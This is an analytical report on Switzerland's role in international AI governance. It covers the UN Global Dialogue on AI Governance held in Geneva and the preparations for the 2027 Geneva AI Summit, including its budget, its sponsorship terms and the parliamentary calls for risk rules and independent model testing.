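- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop and govern AI, so investment and cooperation must continue.
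- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to bring them together.

Probably no government would object to any of these. They contain no deadlines or prohibitions, and they do not directly address the panel's warning about catastrophic harm.

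On the second day, a group of UN agencies led by the ITU and UNESCO presented one of the more practical results, an inventory of the UN system's AI projects. It covered 623 initiatives in 66 UN entities, and only 87 of those initiatives involved more than one entity, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The General Assembly has asked the group to map training and fellowships, look for gaps and report to the Dialogue. The ITU will therefore have a part in the Dialogue even in years when the Dialogue meets in New York.

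### The Freedom Online Coalition and access to the UN

In 2026 Switzerland chaired the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 41 governments that work together on human rights online. Members of the Coalition's advisory network endorsed a joint statement for the Geneva meeting that called for AI governance based on international law and developed through "genuine, inclusive multistakeholder processes". Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* reports that the signatories said the UN's Dialogue would succeed only if it remained inclusive and transparent. They also asked states not to use AI for unlawful surveillance or censorship.

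CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue* reports that the signatories wanted the Dialogue to connect existing processes, such as the Internet Governance Forum and UNESCO's work, instead of building parallel ones. Amandeep Gill, the secretary-general's technology envoy, had already described the event as a "dialogue of dialogues", according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. The FDFA took the same position as the Coalition at a side meeting in Geneva, where its representative and UNESCO's argued that organisers must plan for outside participation from the start, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

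Organisations could attend if they obtained accreditation, but nobody could attend in a personal capacity. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions of campaign groups praised the meeting's co-chairs but found few opportunities to exchange views directly with governments. They thought women and Indigenous peoples had too little voice. They asked for at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels and for a way to contribute without speaking at the meeting.

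The chairmanship also gave Switzerland a way to work in New York. According to the Freedom Online Coalition's February minutes (2026), Switzerland prioritized links between diplomats in Geneva and New York and led the drafting of work plans for the Coalition's networks in both cities. The minutes also link to a notice of the United States' withdrawal, so Switzerland was coordinating a group that the most important AI power had left.

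### Does hosting the Dialogue give Geneva influence?

Supporters of the Dialogue point first to its broad participation. The July 2026 meeting was the first dedicated to AI governance to bring together all UN members, the EU's representative said in EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Countries with advanced AI industries have written most of the existing rules, while those most exposed to the consequences have had the least say, according to an article in IT-Online, a South African technology outlet. A forum where every government has an equal seat partly corrects that. Holding the Dialogue in Geneva, where many poorer states already have missions, also let ministers attend AI for Good in the same week.

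In *AI Week*, the Permanent Mission of Switzerland to the United Nations Office in Geneva presents the Dialogue as one of three major AI governance processes in the city that week, alongside AI for Good and the yearly follow-up to the 2003 information society summit. The other two normally return to Geneva every year, but the Dialogue will return only every other year.

Critics doubt that an equal seat is worth much if the forum cannot act. Aneja and Gupta argue that researchers and civil society groups documented most of the harms under discussion long ago, and that the UN has no authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. They want the Dialogue to press for mandatory disclosure and enforceable limits, and to name the companies and governments responsible for particular harms. The civil society coalitions also asked for bans or moratoria on uses such as biometric mass surveillance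 and harmful social scoring, none of which appears in the four areas of convergence.

The best reply to critics is that a stronger Dialogue might never have been created. Between July and August 2025, governments dropped plans for even a non-binding negotiated declaration, and the resolution then passed without a vote. Including every country probably meant accepting a weaker Dialogue. This explains why the Dialogue is weak but does not answer its critics, because another forum adds little if participants only repeat what they said in earlier ones. The scientific panel is easier to defend, because governments can use its evidence in their own laws without first agreeing with one another.

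The United States has opposed UN-led governance of AI, and Aneja and Gupta describe it as remaining outside the Dialogue or at its edge. Competition is part of the reason. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said his government would do everything to defend American leadership in AI, as the UVEK and EDA paper notes. A leading power has little to gain from a forum where it has the same voice as everyone else, and common rules could constrain its companies. An older American objection is that UN bodies give states too much control over technology. The Dialogue partly addresses this objection by admitting companies and civil society, although governments alone decided its mandate.

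Aneja and Gupta see some benefit in the American absence, because it leaves more room for countries that larger powers usually crowd out. They still consider it a serious weakness, since smaller states often follow Washington's lead. The absence matters for Geneva in particular because Switzerland presents the city as a place where rival powers can meet, which is hard to show when one of the two largest powers stays at the margins.

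As host, Switzerland had some influence over the preparations. It organised a consultation in Geneva with the ITU before the Dialogue, and the EU thanked them both for it in the EEAS's *Consultation on the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Geneva's diplomats could give their views there, but López and Tammsaar, both ambassadors to the UN in New York, chose the topics and wrote the summary. Host countries have no formal say in either.

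The host does have power over entry. The civil society coalitions asked the secretariat to help participants get visas, especially those from poorer countries. Switzerland issues the visas for meetings in Geneva, but a sceptical US government will issue them for the Dialogue in May 2027. If it turns many delegates away, the case for Geneva will become stronger without any Swiss effort.

That New York meeting matters more for substance, because its co-chairs are the ones who must seek common understandings among governments. It comes a month before the Geneva AI Summit, which is not a UN meeting and has no formal part in those consultations. Geneva's next turn to host the Dialogue should come in 2028, but the General Assembly can decide before then, in the session that opens in September 2027, whether to continue the Dialogue and the panel.

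## The Geneva AI Summit of 2027 and the dispute over what it should achieve

The Geneva AI Summit will be the fifth in a series that governments run outside the UN, and each host largely decides what its summit is for. The British prime minister Rishi Sunak convened the first, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to draw attention to the safety risks of rapidly improving AI. A smaller meeting followed in Seoul in May 2024. The Paris summit in February 2025 focused on opportunities instead, and governments outbid one another with investment pledges in the hundreds of billions, as UVEK and EDA noted. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 emphasised development and inclusion, according to Digital Watch's *Weekly #251 AI Summit in Geneva* (2026). Much of the Swiss debate about the 2027 summit is over whether it should return to the safety risks that the series began with.

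### How Switzerland won the summit

According to the two departments, Rösti had told other governments of Swiss interest as early as Bletchley Park. In Paris he publicly proposed Geneva for 2026, although the government still had to discuss the idea (Swissinfo, *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland*). The Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced there that India would hold the next summit, so Switzerland moved its plan back a year. On 25 June 2025 the Federal Council decided to seek the 2027 summit, assuming it would cost the Confederation nothing extra (Federal Council, *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*, 2025).

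No formal procedure exists for choosing a host. UVEK and EDA described an informal troika of the previous, current and next hosts, in which the current host has the main say over who follows. Switzerland therefore had to convince India. Swiss officials had been in touch with the Indian organisers since December 2024. They co-chaired working groups for the New Delhi summit and planned a joint event at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. The budget for the bid was CHF 130,000, including a stand and a Swiss event in New Delhi. Other countries, which the departments did not name, also wanted to host the summit, and by December 2025 India had made no official commitment.

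The Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) states that the Council confirmed the candidacy on 28 January 2026 and declared the funding secure. Three weeks later, President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi that Geneva would be the next host. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reported that he called the city "the epicentre of multilateralism". If hosts continue to have the main say over who hosts next, Switzerland will have that say for the sixth summit, a more tangible power than it gets from hosting the UN's Dialogue.

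### The plan and its cost

On 12 August 2026 the Federal Council (2026) set the theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. It appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who headed CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate. Her tasks include coordinating the preparations, recruiting prominent participants and suggesting possible results. DETEC leads the preparations with the FDFA and the economics department. According to OFCOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the priorities are deliberately open so that the programme can adapt to a fast-moving field.

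The plan also leaves the results open. The Federal Council wants "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" that outlast the summit. An earlier brochure for sponsors was more specific, promising that working groups would make concrete progress beforehand, such as declarations or agreements. The August announcement contains neither word. A declaration is still possible, but the government no longer leads people to expect one.

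The summit itself will take place at the Palexpo centre on 21 and 22 June 2027 and will be open only to invited guests. The departments budgeted for meals for about 2,200 people. The brochure's figure of more than 10,000 covers a whole week of events, and the departments counted on AI for Good to supply much of the programme around the summit.

Switzerland is mainly inviting ministers responsible for AI, not heads of state and government. In July 2026 Rösti said this would allow "concrete" discussions, while in August the government said it needed to save money, according to La Télé's *Rösti veut que le sommet sur l'IA cadre le débat en Suisse* (2026). Saving money was already a reason in June 2025, when UVEK and EDA recommended inviting ministers on cost-benefit grounds, because security, protocol and hospitality for national leaders would add several million francs. They conceded that leaders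 attract more attention, but thought the difference would be smaller in Switzerland because it has no powerful president to showcase.

Their draft budget of December 2025 was as follows.

| Item | CHF |
|---|---|
| Preparation, including the bid | 355,000 |
| Communication and visibility | 575,000 |
| Venue, event agency, logistics and security | 2,900,000 |
| Ministerial programme, including catering | 600,000 |
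| Exhibition areas and evening reception | 455,000 |
| Reserve of 10% | 488,500 |
| Total | 5,373,500 |

By August 2026 the estimated cost of the main event had risen to about CHF 6 million, which is still very low for the series. The departments put the British summit at about CHF 43 million. For the French summit, they gave EUR 13 million excluding security in one draft and about CHF 11 million in the next, without explaining the difference. The Swiss figure could rise further because the draft budget left out the extra security that heads of state and government require, and Switzerland will invite the leaders of the countries that hosted earlier summits.

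The budget allots CHF 85,000 to meetings of about five working groups, which are supposed to prepare the summit's substance, and nearly seven times as much to communication. The comparison is a little unfair, because negotiating a text mostly takes officials' time, which the departments cover from existing budgets. But the budget pays only for the event, not for work that continues after June 2027.

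### What sponsors get

DETEC offered CHF 2 million and the FDFA offered staff and services worth about CHF 1.4 million, which left a gap of about CHF 2 million. The June 2025 draft stated that Switzerland could not host the summit unless outside partners filled it. By December, cantons, companies, foundations, civil society institutions and universities had promised CHF 2.5 million, of which CHF 1.75 million was in writing. La Télé reported that the Federal Council was putting CHF 6 million into the summit, but the official announcement gives that sum only as the cost, and the promises suggest that partners will pay a good part of it.

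The departments offered four levels of partnership, starting at CHF 5,000, 25,000, 75,000 and 250,000. The sponsorship brochure and the detailed list of benefits differ on what the highest level, gold, includes. In the brochure, gold partners take part in a panel and help to shape the side programme. In the list, they get a panellist in a session of the official summit programme, the right to hold their own event in the side programme, six admissions to the invitation-only summit and two places at a dinner for senior executives. Silver partners, from CHF 75,000, can hold a side event but get no place in the official programme.

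In August 2026 the Federal Council said that financial contributions "will not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes". Read narrowly, this is compatible with offering sponsors a place on a panel, since a panellist does not choose the session's topic or draft the ministers' conclusions. Still, a company that pays CHF 250,000 gets a speaking place in the official programme, while a poorer organisation has to earn an invitation. The Council's statement did not withdraw that benefit, and the government does not appear to have published new terms, so it is unclear whether the offer still stands.

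As safeguards, the departments undertook to treat all interested parties equally, required partners to have a sufficient link to Switzerland and approached Swiss organisations first. These rules should keep out companies with no Swiss presence, but not necessarily the large foreign developers with offices in the country. The simplest remedy would be to publish each partner's contribution and mark the panel seats that come with it.

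### Investment and coordination

Rösti told a business forum in Bern on 15 September 2026 that the summit's most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). International cooperation and a planned Swiss AI code came under the "trust" half of the summit's theme. A two-day meeting could realistically produce a code, but its value would depend on who signs it and whether anyone checks that they follow it.

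Rösti has been consistent on regulation. He said in Geneva in July that international governance of AI is a good thing if it is "minimal", as reported in Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). Two days earlier, speaking for the Freedom Online Coalition at the UN's Dialogue, he had put more weight on the dangers, naming arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions. He promised that the Swiss summit would involve developing countries and link the writing of norms more closely with science and practice, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

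The summit as planned suits Rösti's main aim well. It has a communications budget, exhibition space for Swiss research and companies, and thousands of visitors already in the city for AI for Good. The plan does less to support the promise to developing countries. The draft budget has only CHF 30,000 for the expenses of important outside participants such as speakers, so most poorer governments will have to rely on the diplomats they already have in Geneva.

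Schneider wants the summit to build on existing forums, as he said in New Delhi, and to start from areas where governments already agree. He argued there that AI is too broad for any single institution or instrument, and compared it with the engine. Governments and engineers have developed thousands of technical, legal and social norms over 200 years for engines, the machines that contain them and the people who operate them, without creating a world engine authority. Schneider expects AI to need a similar mixture of norms, and he expects Switzerland to act only as a facilitator.

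This suits a host with a small budget and no power over its guests. It also avoids adding another forum to a field that poorer governments already struggle to follow. Schneider wants the DiploFoundation and the Geneva Internet Platform, two long-standing Swiss partners, to help those governments navigate it. But his comparison also supports people who want the summit to achieve more. He pointed out that countries have harmonised the rules for aircraft more than those for cars, because cars mostly stay in one place. The most capable AI models are closer to aircraft, since a developer in one country can offer the same model almost everywhere at once. Gradual adjustment over 200 years may also be too slow for a technology that the UN's own panel found to be outpacing governments.

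### The demand for rules and independent testing

Pressure for a more ambitious summit grew quickly in the autumn of 2026. In the days before Rösti's speech in Bern, several heads of large technology companies called for a slowdown so that people could better understand the dangers of AI. A week later Reich (2026), in *Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert*, reported that 22 heads of state and government wanted stricter international oversight of the most capable systems, while critics warned of a sham solution. Baptiste Hurni's *IA* (2026), a newspaper column by a Social Democrat in the Council of States, the smaller chamber of Parliament, attacked Rösti's formula, arguing that minimal regulation meant maximal danger. Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, reported that by 2 October members of the National Council from every parliamentary group were demanding that the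 summit centre on global AI risks.

Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the National Council, has set out the most detailed alternative. The summit must not end with just a group photo, Andrey (2026), in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, wrote. He wants an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, of the kind that already exists for nuclear energy, large banks and dangerous chemical and biological substances. He also wants standards and the capacity to test AI systems independently, because manufacturers now largely test their own models. He proposes a Swiss model for each part:

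- Geneva would become for critical AI what Basel is for banks, a place where countries negotiate rules for the greatest risks.
- The National Test Institute for Cybersecurity would test AI systems, as the Spiez Laboratory does dangerous substances, and its findings would count internationally.
- A decentralised "AI CERN" would do shared research, to which Switzerland would contribute its open language model Apertus and its supercomputer Alps.

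Andrey reported that members of all the parliamentary groups have submitted a motion demanding this ambition and the necessary funds, and that the Federal Council, after initial hesitation, now recommends accepting it. A motion instructs the government to act only if both chambers adopt it, and the vote was still to come when Andrey wrote on 25 November.

The Federal Council has rejected a different motion, in which Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 co-signatories asked it to use the summit to start an international process towards a binding treaty on the serious risks of especially capable AI. The government shares part of the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Its support for Andrey's motion therefore does not mean it now favours binding international law. De Ventura's motion asks only that a process begin in Geneva, not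 that governments finish a treaty there, so lack of time is not a good reason to refuse it.

The Basel model may explain how the government can accept one motion and reject the other. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and bank supervisors. Members agree on standards that have no legal force of their own, write them into national law and review each other's implementation. An AI version would need no treaty and would fit the Swiss preference for building on existing law.

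An AI equivalent of the Basel Committee would be harder to set up than the comparison implies. The committee's members can enforce agreed standards because they already supervise banks at home, and few governments have an authority with similar powers over AI developers. The committee also began as a small group of rich countries with large banks. An AI group would have to include the United States and China, where the leading developers are, and would probably work best without most of the countries that Switzerland has promised to involve. A June meeting could at most agree on the group's members and what it should examine first.

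Switzerland has more control over independent testing. The government could pay an existing institute to do it without any other country's consent. The institute could examine openly available models straight away. To test the large developers' closed models, it would need access, which a company can grant voluntarily or a law can require. A summit attended by ministers and companies is a good occasion to ask for that access.

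But testing costs money every year. To fund it, as Andrey's motion demands, and still keep to its rule of no extra federal money, the government would have to cut other programmes or find outside funding. Under the draft decision of December 2025, DETEC was to report to the Federal Council on the preparations by the end of 2026 and propose further steps if needed. That would be an obvious moment to settle the question.

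The best argument for Rösti's more modest summit is that the United States is more likely to attend. It sent its vice president to Paris, where the theme was opportunity, and has kept its distance from the UN's Dialogue. If Geneva announces a negotiation on limits, Washington may stay away, and rules without the largest AI power would not cover many of the systems that worry their supporters. But if the host drops every contentious item to secure attendance, the summit will be another general discussion like the one Geneva has just held. Working on tests and standards first is a reasonable compromise, because a government can want to know what a model can do without having decided to restrict it.

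Parliament is not united behind strict rules. Nearly 30 members of both chambers have founded a group on AI, whose president, Dominik Blunschy of the Centre party, wants good conditions for innovation and clear safeguards where necessary. Salesforce, an American software company, and the association swissAI support the group, according to ICTjournal's *Un nouveau groupe parlementaire veut renforcer la place suisse de l'IA* (2026). They contribute expertise and suggest topics but have no vote.

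### Who else is shaping the programme

By December 2025, the government had collected more than 80 suggestions for topics from federal offices and outside groups. ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation concerned with technology and peace, and the conference GenAI Zürich then ran their own consultation. They held an invitation-only round table on 1 April 2026, added written contributions from an open call and sent the resulting report to the government (Digital Watch, *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*). Since August, anyone has been able to announce a preparatory event under the official label "Road to Geneva".

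Outsiders have had plenty of chances to contribute ideas, but it is less clear how the government chooses among them, since the two priorities it announced in August could cover almost any suggestion. According to the sponsorship brochure, the results of panels, round tables and preparatory work will feed directly into the ministers' meeting. This promise will mean little unless Gianotti's team publishes what it passes on to the ministers and what it leaves out.

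The foraus proposal to invite the regulators who enforce technology law would be the easiest to carry out, because it would require neither a new institution nor an agreement among the large powers. Switzerland draws up the guest list for the two days at Palexpo and could give regulators their own working session alongside the ministers.
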